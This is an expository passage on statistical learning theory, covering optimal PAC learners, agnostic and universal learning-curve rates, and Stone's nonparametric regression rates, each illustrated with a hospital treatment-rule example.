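Simon used separate data for each rule, which left a very slowly growing extra factor in his bound. Hanneke removed it with overlapping subsamples. His method splits the data into quarters and makes three recursive calls. Each call works on the first quarter in the same way, and carries along two of the remaining three quarters as extra training data. The quarter that a call leaves out is in the training data of the other two calls, so it serves as the fresh records in Simon's argument. At the end, every subsample gives one fitted rule, and all the rules vote. When the vote is wrong, at least one of the three groups is wrong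 by its own majority, and so are at least a quarter of the rules from the other two groups. The error is therefore at most 12 times the chance of a shared mistake, and Hanneke's bound is

1800/(n + 1) · ( d + ln(18/δ) )

This has the same order as the lower bound, and it settled the realizable case after more than thirty years. The method is clumsy, though, because it fits 59,049 rules for about a million records.

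Larsen then showed that bagging, a heuristic Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, does as well. Bagging draws samples from the records at random with replacement, fits a rule to each sample and takes a majority vote of the rules. Larsen's theorem requires only 18 · ln(2n/δ) samples, each at least 2% as large as the original data, where n is the number of records and 1 − δ is the confidence. For a million records and 99% confidence, that is 345 samples.

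The simplest scheme that could work splits the records into three blocks, fits one rule to each and takes their majority vote. In *Majority-of-Three*, Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) proved that its expected error has the optimal order, which a single ERM rule can't achieve in general. Their bound on the error at a given confidence had an extra doubly logarithmic factor, which they conjectured was unnecessary. In June 2026, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, with a bound of 10^7 · (d + log(1/δ))/n.

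Their argument turns the question round. Instead of fixing a rule and asking which patients it gets wrong, fix a patient and let α be the probability that a rule fitted to a random block of m records gets this patient wrong. The expected error of one rule is the average of α over patients. The chance that two independent rules both get a patient wrong is the average of α². For any level a, patients with α above a have a total probability of at most a constant times (d/(ma)) · log(e/a). If there were more of them, a block would contain so many that a rule that fitted them all could hardly be wrong about the rest. In the average of α², every such group counts with an additional weight a, which cancels the a in the denominator, and what remains of the logarithm adds up to a constant. A single rule has no such weight to cancel it. (For the bound at a given confidence, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy carry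 the same argument through for several test patients at a time.)

In the example with 10,000 readings, each of three blocks of 20,000 records does not contain about 1,350 of the ordinary readings. Suppose the fitting program always picks the first ten absent readings on some fixed list, an unfavourable case because it makes shared mistakes more likely. The majority vote is then wrong about three readings on average, or 0.03% of patients, against 0.07% for one rule fitted to all the data. If the program picked among the absent readings at random, shared mistakes would almost vanish. The vote is "treat" for about three readings, so it isn't a rule in the class.

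### Matching the floor when L* is above zero

With noisy labels ERM does much better relative to the floor. When L* is a fixed positive number, its excess error is of order √(d/n), which no learner can improve on. The interesting range lies between that case and L* = 0. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, showed that the main term in ERM's excess error is at most of order √(L* · d · ln(1/L*)/n), and that every proper learner has to pay the extra factor √ln(1/L*) on some problem. The factor is about 1.5 for L* = 10%, 2.1 for 1% and 3 for 0.01%. (Their lower bound for proper learners requires L* to be at least of order (d/n) · ln(n/d).)

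Their hard case resembles the example with the absent readings. There are about d/L* readings, every rule in the class gives the wrong answer on exactly d of them, and the learner must find the d readings where wrong answers add the least error. There are roughly (1/L*)^d possible choices, and the logarithm of that number, d · ln(1/L*), replaces d in the bound. A learner that can use rules outside the class can give the right answer everywhere.

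Hanneke and colleagues also built the first learner that provably beats ERM here. It looks for two nearly optimal rules that often disagree. Exactly one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, so both must have an error rate below L* on the patients they agree about. Restricting the problem to those patients makes it a little easier, and the learner repeats this step until ERM is at no disadvantage on what remains. It then fits a separate rule to the few disputed patients. The method reaches the √(L*d/n) term but multiplies the d/n term by ln⁵(n/d), which is about 66,000 when there are 10,000 examples for each unit of d.

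Mathiasen and colleagues removed that factor too. Their learner is deterministic and doesn't need to know L* or δ. For every distribution and every n, with probability at least 1 − δ, its risk is at most

L* + 2 · 10^8 · ( √(L*(d + log(48/δ))/n) + (d + log(48/δ))/n )

Apart from the constants, this is the lower bound.

The construction starts from a leave-one-out problem. The learner sees n readings and all but one of their labels, and has to predict the hidden label. We hide each label in turn and count the mistakes. Hiding a label leaves two possible labellings of the whole sample, which differ only in that label. The learner has to choose one, and it is wrong if the other is true. Designing a learner therefore amounts to deciding, for each such pair, which labelling it will get wrong.

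Three records illustrate this for a class of cut-off rules, each of which treats every reading above its cut. In order of increasing reading, such a rule can produce the labellings 000, 001, 011 and 111. It can't produce 010, 100, 101 or 110, though some cut-off comes within one mistake of each. Twelve pairs of labellings differ in one place, and each pair forces one mistake, so any learner has twelve mistakes to distribute. Only three of the pairs consist of two labellings that a cut-off can produce. The learner can assign the mistakes from these pairs so that 000, 001 and 011 take one each and 111 takes none. The other nine mistakes can go to the four labellings that no cut-off fits, two or three to each. The learner then errs at most once if some cut-off is perfect, and makes more mistakes only where the best cut-off also errs.

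For a general class of VC dimension d, Mathiasen and colleagues prove that the mistakes can always be distributed so that a labelling on which the best rule makes k mistakes takes at most

k + 120√(dk) + 7202d

Dividing by n gives the form of the lower bound, which is the best-in-class error plus a square-root term plus a d/n term. The factor in front of k must be exactly 1. Philip Long distributed the mistakes in a similar way in 1999, but with a factor of 15, which is useless for a problem with L* = 10%.

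To get the factor down to 1, the proof first allows a pair to split its mistake between its two labellings. The learner tosses a coin for every record except the hidden one, fits the best rule to the records that come up heads, and uses that rule to predict the hidden label. Since the hidden label plays no part in the fit, the prediction is the same for both labellings of the pair, so it is wrong for exactly one of them. Each labelling's share of the mistake is the probability, over the coin tosses, that the prediction is wrong for it. On the records it was fitted to, the rule makes no more mistakes than the best rule for the whole sample. On the others, it can do worse only as far as rules in the class can match random coin tosses, which for a class of VC dimension d and n records is limited to the order of √(dn). The same shares satisfy such a bound for every subset of the records at once,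 which allows √(dn) to be replaced by √(dk). Philip Hall's theorem about assignments then turns the shares into whole mistakes.

A good leave-one-out count controls only the average error, and some learners with the best possible average error still do badly far too often. Mathiasen and colleagues therefore run the rule on the first third of the records, then add one record at a time until they have used two thirds, and average all the resulting predictions. This average lies between −1 and 1, and they use the last third of the records to choose the threshold above which it counts as "treat". A majority vote would be simpler, but it can double the risk, which ruins the result unless L* is zero.

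The authors had doubted whether their central inequality was true. They worked through simple classes such as intervals and rectangles with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and these cases led them to the general argument. Afterwards they gave GPT-5.6 Sol the inequality and hints for the later steps, but no hint for proving the inequality itself. In 11 of 16 runs, the model produced an essentially correct outline of the whole proof.

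When there are more than two possible labels, two measures of richness replace the VC dimension. The Natarajan dimension governs the square-root term, and the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension governs the 1/n term. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) establishes the optimal order at every fixed L* for this case as well. The Lean 4 proof checker has verified the proofs of its main theorems.

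### Rules with gaps, and labels without noise

Two further papers change the assumptions in opposite directions, one to make the learner's task more general and the other to make it easier.

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) allows rules that give no answer for some readings. Such rules can express the assumption that no patient lies close to the boundary between the two groups. A missing answer counts as a mistake. ERM can fail badly here, however small the VC dimension. Suppose the class contains the rule "leave everyone" and every rule that answers "leave" for a finite list of readings and nothing for the rest. No rule answers "treat", so the VC dimension is zero. If no patient needs treatment, "leave everyone" makes no mistakes. But a rule that lists only the readings on record fits the data just as well, so ERM may choose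 it, and it has no answer for a patient with a new reading.

Despite this, the number of examples a learner needs for excess error ε has the same order as for ordinary rules, (d + log(1/δ))/ε². The lower bound has been known since 2021, but the best previous learner used up to log²(d/ε) times as many examples, a factor of about 85 for d = 100 and ε = 1%. Zou's deterministic learner removes this factor. It uses the averaging and the threshold from Mathiasen and colleagues but predicts the hidden labels by a different method.

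*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) keeps ordinary rules and assumes that the labels have no noise. Two patients with the same reading always have the same outcome, although no rule in the class need be right about every patient. L* can then be well above zero only because the class is a poor fit. The usual lower bound uses labels that behave like near-fair coins, which are no longer possible because a single example reveals the label for its reading and the learner can memorise it.

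How much this helps depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of readings on which two of its rules disagree. If K is finite, then for a fixed confidence level a learner needs at most about K^(1/3) · d^(2/3)/ε examples, up to logarithms, and some classes require that many. The rate exponent is then 1 instead of ½. With K = 1,000, d = 8 and ε = 1%, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner needs 4,000 examples instead of 80,000. Rules on a list of 1,000 diagnosis codes have a diameter of at most 1,000. Intervals on a continuous scale have infinite diameter, and for such classes the number of examples again grows like 1/ε². The hard distributions for these classes place a small probability on a great many readings, most of which the learner never sees, and make one label slightly more likely than the other on each.

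### What "optimal" means for these learners

In these theorems a learner is optimal if its worst-case error is at most a constant times the lower bound, with the same constant for all classes, distributions and sample sizes. The proofs do not bound that constant tightly. For interval rules, the classic bound for ERM guarantees an error of 1% with 95% confidence from about 6,700 records, while Hanneke's bound for his optimal learner needs 1.4 million. Hanneke's bound becomes the better of the two only when n is more than 10^270 times d. The bound of Mathiasen and colleagues has an even larger constant. If L* is 10%, their guarantee for the risk stays above 100% until n is about five quadrillion times d.

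These figures come from the proofs and needn't match the learners' performance. The vote of three, for example, beat a single rule at 60,000 records. But the theorems can't rank two learners that both have the optimal order, so a hospital couldn't use them to choose between the two. They don't account for running time either. The leave-one-out rule of Mathiasen and colleagues chooses among ways to distribute mistakes over all 2^n labellings, of which there are about 10^90 for 300 records.

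The guarantee is also for the worst class and the worst distribution. For single cut-offs, ERM loses no logarithmic factor, because any rule that fits the data has an error of order 1/n. On noisy problems, it loses only a factor of √ln(1/L*). For a fixed distribution, the error may fall much faster than any of these bounds suggest. The constant is settled only in the noisiest case. In that case, when the class contains every labelling of d readings, Kontorovich and Pinelis show that ERM's worst-case excess error approaches the exact lower bound of 0.17·√(d/n) as n/d grows, so no other learner can reduce this worst-case error by more than a vanishing fraction.

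## One fixed distribution: exponential, power-law and arbitrarily slow curves

The hospital has one population of patients and wants to know how its error will fall as its records accumulate. Bounds of order d/n and √(d/n) don't answer that question, because the worst distribution can change with the sample size. On one fixed distribution, the error may fall exponentially, as a power of n, or more slowly than any power. The rate the hospital can count on depends on its class of rules, but surprisingly little on the VC dimension.

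### From one rare reading to many

As with the hospital's one unusual reading, if a reading has probability p, the chance that a new patient has it and none of the n records contains it is p(1 − p)^n. The table gives this chance for three values of p, followed by its largest value over all p.

| Probability of the reading | 10 records | 100 records | 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 0.0003% | practically zero |
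| 1% | 0.9% | 0.37% | 0.00004% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.037% |
| Largest value over all p | 3.5% | 0.37% | 0.037% |

At 1,000 records, a reading with p = 1% contributes about 4·10^-7, while the maximum over p is about 4·10^-4, more than 800 times as much. The last row falls only like 1/n because the maximum occurs at a different p for each n.

A single distribution can still produce a power law if it contains rare readings at every scale. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) analyses a very simple case with infinitely many possible readings, where reading i has probability θ_i and a fixed label. The learner memorises its records. It repeats the recorded label if a new patient's reading is on record, and otherwise Hutter counts an error. The expected error after n records is the sum over i of θ_i(1 − θ_i)^n. Each term eventually falls exponentially, but there is always another that falls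 more slowly.

Now let θ_i be proportional to i^-(α+1) for some α > 0. This is a Zipf distribution, and the frequencies of words in a text roughly follow one. After n records the learner has probably seen the readings with θ_i above 1/n and probably missed those below. The dividing line lies where i^(α+1) is about n, so at rank n^(1/(α+1)). All the readings beyond rank i have a total probability of order i^-α. Putting in the rank of the dividing line gives

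expected error of order n^(−α/(1+α))

So the rate exponent is b = α/(1 + α), which can be anything between 0 and 1. For α = 1, b is ½ and the error is about 0.69/√n, or 0.7% at 10,000 records. For α = 0.1, b is 1/11 and halving the error takes 2,048 times as many records. If the probabilities fall exponentially with rank, b is 1.

If there are only finitely many readings, the slowest exponential eventually dominates the error, which then no longer follows a power law. With a million readings and α = 1, for example, the rarest has a probability of about 6·10^-13, so the final exponential phase starts only after more than a trillion records.

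Hutter calls this a toy model because the learner infers nothing about one reading from another. He also warns about running averages of the error, which some people plot instead of the error itself. The first mistake never drops out of a running average, so the average can't fall faster than 1/n, even if the error itself decays exponentially.

### Convergence without a speed limit

The power law limits every learner, not just the memorising one, if a coin toss decides the label of each reading. A learner can then only guess on the readings it hasn't seen, so its error, averaged over the tosses, is at least half their total probability. With rarer readings, the error can fall arbitrarily slowly. If θ_i is proportional to 1/(i·log² i), the unseen probability falls only like 1/log n, so the hospital must square the number of its records to halve it, going from 1,000 to a million, and then to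 a trillion to halve it again.

Devroye (1982) proved the general statement in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, extending a result of Cover's. For any learner, any Bayes error between 0 and ½, and any sequence a_n of positive numbers that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution with that Bayes error on which the learner's error exceeds the Bayes error by more than a_n at infinitely many sample sizes. The distribution depends on the learner and the sequence, but not on n. These sample sizes can be very sparse, for instance one between each power of ten and the next.

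The theorem still allows a learner's error to converge to the Bayes error on every distribution. Statisticians have known such learners since Stone's work of 1977, including nearest-neighbour rules with a suitably growing number of neighbours. But as Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996) explain in *Slow Rates of Convergence*, no rule converges at a specified rate for all distributions. Guaranteeing a rate therefore requires an assumption about the distribution, usually that some rule in a given class is perfect or close to it.

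### Floors that hold for one distribution

Antos and Lugosi (1998), in *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, asked whether the lower bound of order d/n still holds under that assumption when the distribution must stay fixed as n grows, and answered the question for several classes. They call a sequence a_n a strong minimax lower bound if, for every learner, there is one distribution and one correct rule on which the learner's expected error is at least a_n for infinitely many n.

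Some classes have no such bound of order 1/n. A finite class has finitely many wrong rules, so the chance that any of them fits all n records falls exponentially on every distribution. This holds whatever the class's VC dimension, which can be any finite number. The error can also fall exponentially for an infinite class. One example is the class of all rules that answer "treat" for a finite list of readings and "leave" for everything else. It shatters every finite set, so its VC dimension is infinite and no worst-case guarantee exists. But suppose a learner answers "treat" only for readings that its records show as treated. If the true list has 40 readings, the learner's expected error is a sum of at most 40 terms of the form p(1 − p)^n, where p is the probability of a reading on the list, and this sum falls exponentially.

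Cut-offs on a continuous scale are harder. Suppose readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A new patient's reading lies between two neighbouring records, each about 1/n away on average. If the unknown cut-off is also between those neighbours, the learner has to guess which side of the new reading it is on. The best guess is wrong with a probability equal to the smaller gap, which averages 1/(2n). With k groups of patients, each with its own cut-off, the average error is about k/(2n). Antos and Lugosi prove that for every learner there are k fixed cut-offs for which the error exceeds (1 − ε)·k/(2n) at infinitely many sample sizes, for every ε > 0. The VC dimension of this class is k and some learner always has an error of at most k/n, so this lower bound is within a factor of two of the best possible.

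The calculation with the two gaps averages over the position of the cut-off. A large average doesn't guarantee that one fixed cut-off is bad at infinitely many sample sizes, because the bad position may change with the sample size. Antos and Lugosi show that such a cut-off exists if the worst candidate stays within a constant factor of the average at infinitely many sample sizes. This factor is about 4 for the cut-offs. In Hutter's model with coin-toss labels it is 2, so every learner has a fixed labelling on which its error is close to or above half the power law at infinitely many sample sizes.

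They also give an example without the condition. Patients' readings are whole numbers, and exactly one number calls for treatment. That number and the readings are all drawn from the distribution proportional to 1/(i·log² i). Averaged over the choice of number, the error is at least of order n^-2.5, yet for each number separately the error of a suitable learner falls exponentially. Nearly all the bounds in the earlier sections rely on an average over candidates, so they can give a power law even when the error for every single candidate falls faster.

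The lower bound of order k/n on the error also holds for many classes with k parameters. These include halfspaces (rules that compare a weighted sum of measurements with a threshold), balls, ellipsoids, boxes and some neural networks.

### Three rates when some rule is perfect

Antos and Lugosi found that neither the VC dimension nor the related counts of labellings decide which classes have such a floor. Bousquet and colleagues found what does, at least for the type of curve. In their definition a class has universal rate R if there is one learner such that, for every distribution with L* = 0, there are constants C and c for which

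expected error ≤ C · R(cn) for all n

The constants in a universal rate may depend on the distribution, whereas a minimax bound needs the same constants for every distribution. For every class with at least three rules, the best universal rate is e^-n, 1/n or arbitrarily slow. No class has a best rate in between, such as 1/n² or 1/√n.

Which case holds depends on a game between a learner and an opponent. In each round the opponent names a reading, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent declares the prediction wrong. The opponent may do this only if some rule in the class fits all the labels declared so far, including the new one. An *infinite Littlestone tree* is a strategy that lets the opponent continue forever, whatever the learner predicts. It has a reading at every node and one branch for each of the two labels, and for every finite path from the root, some rule in the class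 fits the labels along the path.

Cut-offs on a continuous scale have such a tree, because the opponent can name ½, then ¼ or ¾, and so on, and there is always another cut-off between the numbers already named. With whole-number cut-offs there is no such tree, because the learner always makes a finite number of mistakes. If the opponent opens with 1,000, the learner predicts "leave", and the opponent declares "treat", then the cut-off is at most 1,000, and a learner that halves the remaining range makes about ten more mistakes. The opponent could have opened with a larger number, so the number of mistakes has no limit set in advance.

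If the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, some learner makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence of examples that fits the class. When the examples are drawn at random from one distribution, there is some number B of them after which this learner has zero error with probability at least, say, ¾. One can then split n examples into batches of size B, train a copy of the learner on each batch, and take a majority vote. The vote is wrong only if about half the copies are, and the probability of that is exponentially small in n/B. The learner does not know B, because B depends on the distribution, and much of the proof deals with this problem.

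If there is an infinite Littlestone tree, the error can't fall faster than 1/n. Follow a random path down the tree and give the reading at depth k, counted from 0, a probability of 2^-(k+1). After n records, there is a chance of about 1/e that none of them came from depth log₂ n or beyond. In that case, the label at depth log₂ n is still equally likely to be either value, and the reading there has probability 1/(2n), so the error averaged over paths is at least about 1/(4en). The error counted here is at most twice that average on any path, so some single path has an error of order 1/n for infinitely many n. The argument works because, for every sample size, the distribution contains a reading with probability of about 1/n whose label can't be inferred from the more common readings.

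Rates can be arbitrarily slow when the class has an infinite *VCL tree* (for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone). Counting the top node as level 1, each node at level k of this tree holds k readings and has a branch for every possible labelling of them. Given a sequence a_n that tends to zero, choose a share p of the patients and a sample size n at which a_n is below p/10. Spread the share p over a node with more than 2n readings, and make everything deeper in the tree so rare that n records will probably miss it. At least half of the node's readings are then missing from the records, so the learner can only guess their labels and errs on about p/4 of all patients or more. Repeating this with ever smaller p, deeper in the tree, gives one distribution on which the error exceeds a_n infinitely often. The class of all rules on the whole numbers has an infinite VCL tree.

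A class with infinite VC dimension can still be learnable at an exponential rate. Suppose the readings come in blocks, with k readings in block k, and each rule treats some selection of readings from a single block. The class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite. But one treated patient in the data reveals the block, which leaves only finitely many rules. If we add cut-offs on a separate continuous scale, the universal rate becomes 1/n and the VC dimension is still infinite.

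Positive halfspaces, which are halfspaces with positive weights, show the same contrast in a more natural setting. The rate is exponential if all measurements are whole numbers and 1/n if they are continuous. For a hospital, this difference matters less in practice. Every laboratory rounds its readings, so the number of distinct cut-offs is finite, but if there are 1,000 equally common values, the error of a learned cut-off still falls like 1/n up to about 1,000 records and decays exponentially only after that.

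### The constant, and records without outcomes

The three rates leave open how large the constant in front of 1/n is. Bousquet, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves*, settled that, and with it the question that Antos and Lugosi had left open. Their VCL dimension is the largest d for which the class has an infinite tree with d readings at every node and a branch for each of their 2^d labellings. It is never larger than the VC dimension. If it is finite, then up to constant factors

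d/n ≤ best achievable error ≤ d/n + C·e^(−cn)

For every learner, the lower bound holds on some fixed distribution at infinitely many n. A single learner attains the upper bound on every distribution at every n. Only the constants C and c depend on the distribution.

Suppose a rule consists of a cut-off for a blood reading plus a free choice of "treat" or "leave" for each of 100 diagnosis codes, and every patient has either a reading or a code. The VC dimension is 101. A path down the tree can use each code only once, because its label is then fixed. The codes therefore run out within 100 levels, leaving only single readings, so the VCL dimension is 1. Whatever the hospital's distribution, the error is eventually of order 1/n, even though the worst-case error is of order 101/n at every sample size. At each n, the worst case is a population in which each code has probability about 1/n.

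A class can also have infinite VCL dimension without an infinite VCL tree of the growing kind. Its universal rate is still 1/n, but no single constant works for all distributions, because for every c there is a distribution on which the error is at least c/n for infinitely many n.

In the construction with the random path, a hospital could beat the lower bound if it had a large stock of blood readings without recorded outcomes, because it could work out the path, and with it the labels, from which readings occur. The 2022 paper by Bousquet and colleagues instead uses a hard distribution of readings that depends only on the class, so we can assume the learner knows it in advance and is uncertain only about the labels. For classes of finite VCL dimension, unlabelled records therefore can't reduce the lower bound by more than a constant factor.

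### Four rates when no rule is perfect

The possible rates are different when labels are noisy or the class is a poor fit. Hanneke and Moran proved in January 2026 that the best universal rate for the excess error is then one of four: e^-n, e^-o(n), o(n^-1/2) or arbitrarily slow. Finite classes have the rate e^-n. The rate for an infinite class depends on the same trees as before. It is e^-o(n) if the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, o(n^-1/2) if it has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, and arbitrarily slow if it has an infinite VCL tree.

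For a finite class the proof is short and uses ERM. Let ε be the gap in risk between the best rule and the next best. With M rules, ERM picks a worse one with probability at most 2M·e^(−ε²n/2). Suppose the hospital chooses among 101 cut-offs and the gap is 2 percentage points. The bound is above 100%, and therefore uninformative, until about 26,500 records, but at 100,000 records it is below one in a million. With a gap of 0.2 points these sample sizes are a hundred times larger, so an exponential bound can be uninformative even with two million records.

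An infinite class may have no smallest gap, because its rules can come arbitrarily close to the best one, and this is where the e^-o(n) rate comes from. For any function ψ(n) that grows more slowly than n, such as n/log n, some learner has an excess error of at most C·e^(−ψ(cn)) on every distribution. But every learner has some distribution on which its excess error falls more slowly than any exponential at infinitely many n.

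The rate o(n^-1/2) has the quantifiers in a different order. One learner's excess error falls faster than n^-1/2 on every distribution, by a factor that grows without limit but can grow arbitrarily slowly. No learner can guarantee a specific faster rate, such as n^-0.51. Roughly, the learner eventually finds the better label for every reading whose labels have a fixed bias, so the share of patients whose readings are still in doubt shrinks to zero. The excess error is of the order of the square root of that share divided by n, and the share can shrink arbitrarily slowly.

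Distributions that the class fits poorly are easy. In the hospital whose patients need treatment in a middle band as well as at the extremes, the best interval rule is worse than the Bayes rule. Given enough samples, a learner that converges to the Bayes error on every distribution will beat every rule in the class, so its excess error becomes negative. Hanneke and Moran include such a learner in theirs to handle these cases.

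ERM does worse than the best learner on many infinite classes. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, found that its rate with noise is e^-n if the class is finite, o(n^-1/2) if the class is infinite with finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slow if the VC dimension is infinite. These rates are for the worst-case ERM, which breaks ties badly. The table compares the results.

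| Class of rules | Worst case over distributions, L* = 0 | Universal rate, L* = 0 | Universal rate, any L* | ERM, any L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many rules | 1/n | e^-n | e^-n | e^-n |
| Cut-offs on whole numbers | 1/n | e^-n | e^-o(n) | o(n^-1/2) |
| Any selection within one block | no guarantee | e^-n | e^-o(n) | arbitrarily slow |
| Cut-offs on a continuous scale | 1/n | 1/n | o(n^-1/2) | o(n^-1/2) |
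| All rules on whole numbers | no guarantee | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

ERM can learn more slowly than other learners even when L* is zero. Its rate is 1/n on cut-offs over the whole numbers, and log(n)/n on the class in which each rule treats a single whole number. Other learners have exponential rates on both classes. Bousquet and colleagues give a class with an exponential rate on which some ERM learners are arbitrarily slow. Each rule in this class treats at least half of one block, and an ERM learner whose records include only untreated patients may keep choosing a block that those records happen not to contradict.

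### One learner with both guarantees

The learner with the best worst-case bound can differ from the one with the best universal rate. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) studies a problem where this happens. The learner is given M ready-made predictors and must do about as well as the best of them in squared error. The best achievable worst-case excess error is of order log(M)/n. ERM's is larger, of order √(log(M)/n), but on every fixed distribution the probability that ERM finds the best predictor approaches 1 exponentially fast.

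The biased coins show why a learner that picks one predictor does badly in the worst case. Suppose one predictor always answers 0, the other always answers 1, and the outcome is 1 with probability ½ + e or ½ − e. Picking the wrong predictor adds 2e to the error, and when e is of order 1/√n the learner often picks wrongly. Always answering ½ has a squared error of ¼, far below that of either predictor. Several standard methods take advantage of this by averaging the estimates they make along the way, and some of them attain the worst-case rate. The average still includes the estimates from the first few records, each with a weight of about 1/n, so its error can't fall exponentially on every distribution.

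Q-aggregation chooses weights for the predictors by a criterion that combines the error of their weighted average with the average of their separate errors. Of the nine methods Høgsgaard and colleagues compared, it is the only one for which they could show the strongest form of both guarantees.

With infinitely many predictors, no method can in general have both exponential curves on every fixed distribution and a worst-case excess error of order 1/n. For a certain countable class and set of distributions, and for any function φ(n) of at least 4, every learner fails in one of two ways at infinitely many sample sizes n. Either there is a fixed distribution on which it has some excess error with probability at least about e^(−c·n/φ(n)), or there are distributions that vary with n on which its excess error is above order 1/φ(n) with constant probability. A learner with exponential curves on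 every distribution corresponds to a constant φ and has no worst-case guarantee. A learner with a worst-case excess error of order 1/n corresponds to φ(n) = n, and on some distribution its probability of having excess error is above a positive constant at infinitely many n. Between these, φ(n) = √n gives a worst-case excess error of order 1/√n and curves that fall like e^(−c√n). Q-aggregation of a learner with exponential curves and a learner with a worst-case excess error of order 1/n attains every such compromise with φ up to order n.

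The minimax rate and the fast learning curves for fixed distributions may come from different learners, so the minimax rate can be pictured as the upper envelope of those curves only where a single learner achieves both.

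## Smooth functions of many variables and labels of varying noise

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days a patient will stay, using k measurements that each run from 0 to 1. It has no class of rules to choose from and knows only that similar patients tend to have similar outcomes. Let f(x) be the average stay of patients with measurements x. Individual stays vary around f(x), and with squared loss their variance around f(x) is the Bayes error. The excess error of a prediction g(x) is the average of (g(x) − f(x))² over patients.

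Statisticians describe how gradually f changes by its smoothness, s. With s = 1, f can change by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. With s = 2, the slope of f obeys such a limit too, and so on for higher derivatives. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that the best worst-case excess error over all functions of smoothness s is of order

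n^(−2s/(2s + k))

Stone states the result for the unsquared distance between g and f, which has half this exponent.

### Why small bumps set the limit

We start with a flat function and divide the range of each of the k measurements into intervals of width h, which gives h^-k cells. We then put one small bump in each cell, pointing either up or down.

Smoothness limits the height of the bumps. With s = 1, f can rise only in proportion to distance, so a bump of width h has height at most of order h. With s = 2, the slope must also build up gradually, which limits the height to order h². In general, the limit is of order h^s.

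The learner has to find the direction of each bump from the records in its cell, of which there are about n·h^k. As with the biased coin, the evidence in each record is proportional to the square of the difference it has to reveal, here h^(2s). The evidence per cell is therefore of order n·h^(2s+k), and it stays below a constant as long as h is at most of order n^(−1/(2s+k)). At that width the learner gets the direction wrong in a fixed share of the cells. Each wrong direction adds a squared error of order h^(2s) for the patients in that cell, and substituting the width gives Stone's rate. (This is Assouad's method with one question per cell.)

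Suppose there is only one measurement, the average stay can change by at most 10 days over its range, and individual stays have a standard deviation of 2 days around that average. The lecture notes *Varshamov-Gilbert lemma, Nonparametric regression* (Kandasamy, Pickens and Shimizu, 2023) use tents as bumps, which rise and fall at the steepest permitted slope. With 10,000 evenly spread records, 44 tents fit, each 0.11 days high and covering about 227 records. Turning a tent upside down shifts the average stay in its cell by 0.11 days, but chance alone moves the average of 227 stays by about 0.13 days. Assouad's method then gives a lower bound of about 0.002 on the excess error, which corresponds to a typical error of about an hour.

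A simple learner comes within a constant factor of the lower bound. To predict a new patient's stay, it averages the stays of all recorded patients in a window around the new patient's measurements. A wider window adds error by including less similar patients, and a narrower one adds error by averaging fewer patients. Nemirovski, in *Topics in Non-Parametric Statistics*, balances the two errors and gets the same width as in the lower-bound argument, apart from constants. For s above 1, the learner fits a polynomial inside the window instead of a constant. In the example, a window of width 0.03 gives an excess error of at most about 0.02, roughly ten times the lower bound.

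The earlier *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators* (Stone, 1980) shows that the exponent is the same when the learner only has to predict for one fixed patient, so the difficulty doesn't come from having to learn the whole function. The hard case is telling a function with a single bump at that patient's measurements from one with no bump, because records from far away give no information about the bump. The proof also covers yes-or-no outcomes, so it applies to estimating the probability η(x) that a patient needs treatment.

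Estimating the slope of f is harder than estimating f itself. With one measurement and s = 2, the squared error falls like n^(−4/5) for f but only like n^(−2/5) for its slope. If the hospital cares about the largest error over all patients instead of the average, the rate is also slower, with (log n)/n in place of 1/n, because among many cells some estimates will be unusually far off by chance.

### The curse of dimensionality

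| Number of measurements k | Exponent, s = 1 | Data to halve the excess error | Exponent, s = 2 | Data to halve the excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 2.8 times | 4/5 | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 1/2 | 4 times | 2/3 | 2.8 times |
| 10 | 1/6 | 64 times | 2/7 | 11 times |
| 100 | 1/51 | 2^51, or about 2 × 10^15 times | 1/26 | 67 million times |

To halve the squared error when s = 1, the learner has to make its cells narrower by a factor of √2. In ten dimensions that gives 32 times as many cells, and each needs twice as many records because the bumps are lower, which accounts for the factor of 64. With 100 measurements, the number of cells grows by a factor of 2^50. Statisticians call this growth with dimension the curse of dimensionality.

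More smoothness makes the error fall faster, but the exponent reaches ½ only when s is half the number of measurements, so a function of 100 measurements would need 50 well-behaved derivatives.

### Assumptions that change the exponent

The lower bound depends on noise. If stays followed exactly from the measurements, a single record inside a bump would reveal its direction, and bumps could go undetected only in cells without records. Such cells are about n^(−1/k) wide, which gives a squared error of order n^(−2s/k). García and Petersen (2025), in *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions*, contrast Stone's rate with this noiseless rate, which they credit to a 2023 paper by Krieg and Sonnleitner. With s = 1, removing the noise raises the exponent from 2/3 to 2 for one measurement but only from 1/6 to 1/5 for ten, where halving the error still takes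 32 times the data. Most of the curse of dimensionality therefore comes from the number of cells, not from the noise.

The proof also assumes that the density of patients' measurements has an upper limit, so that patients are spread out over all k dimensions. Stone remarked in 1980 that the rate probably stops being a lower bound at a point where the density goes to infinity. The assumption can fail when measurements depend on each other. If 100 laboratory values all follow smoothly from two underlying quantities, the patients lie on a two-dimensional surface. Only about h^-2 cells then contain anyone, and the same calculation with 2 in place of k gives an exponent of 2s/(2s + 2), which is ½ for s = 1.

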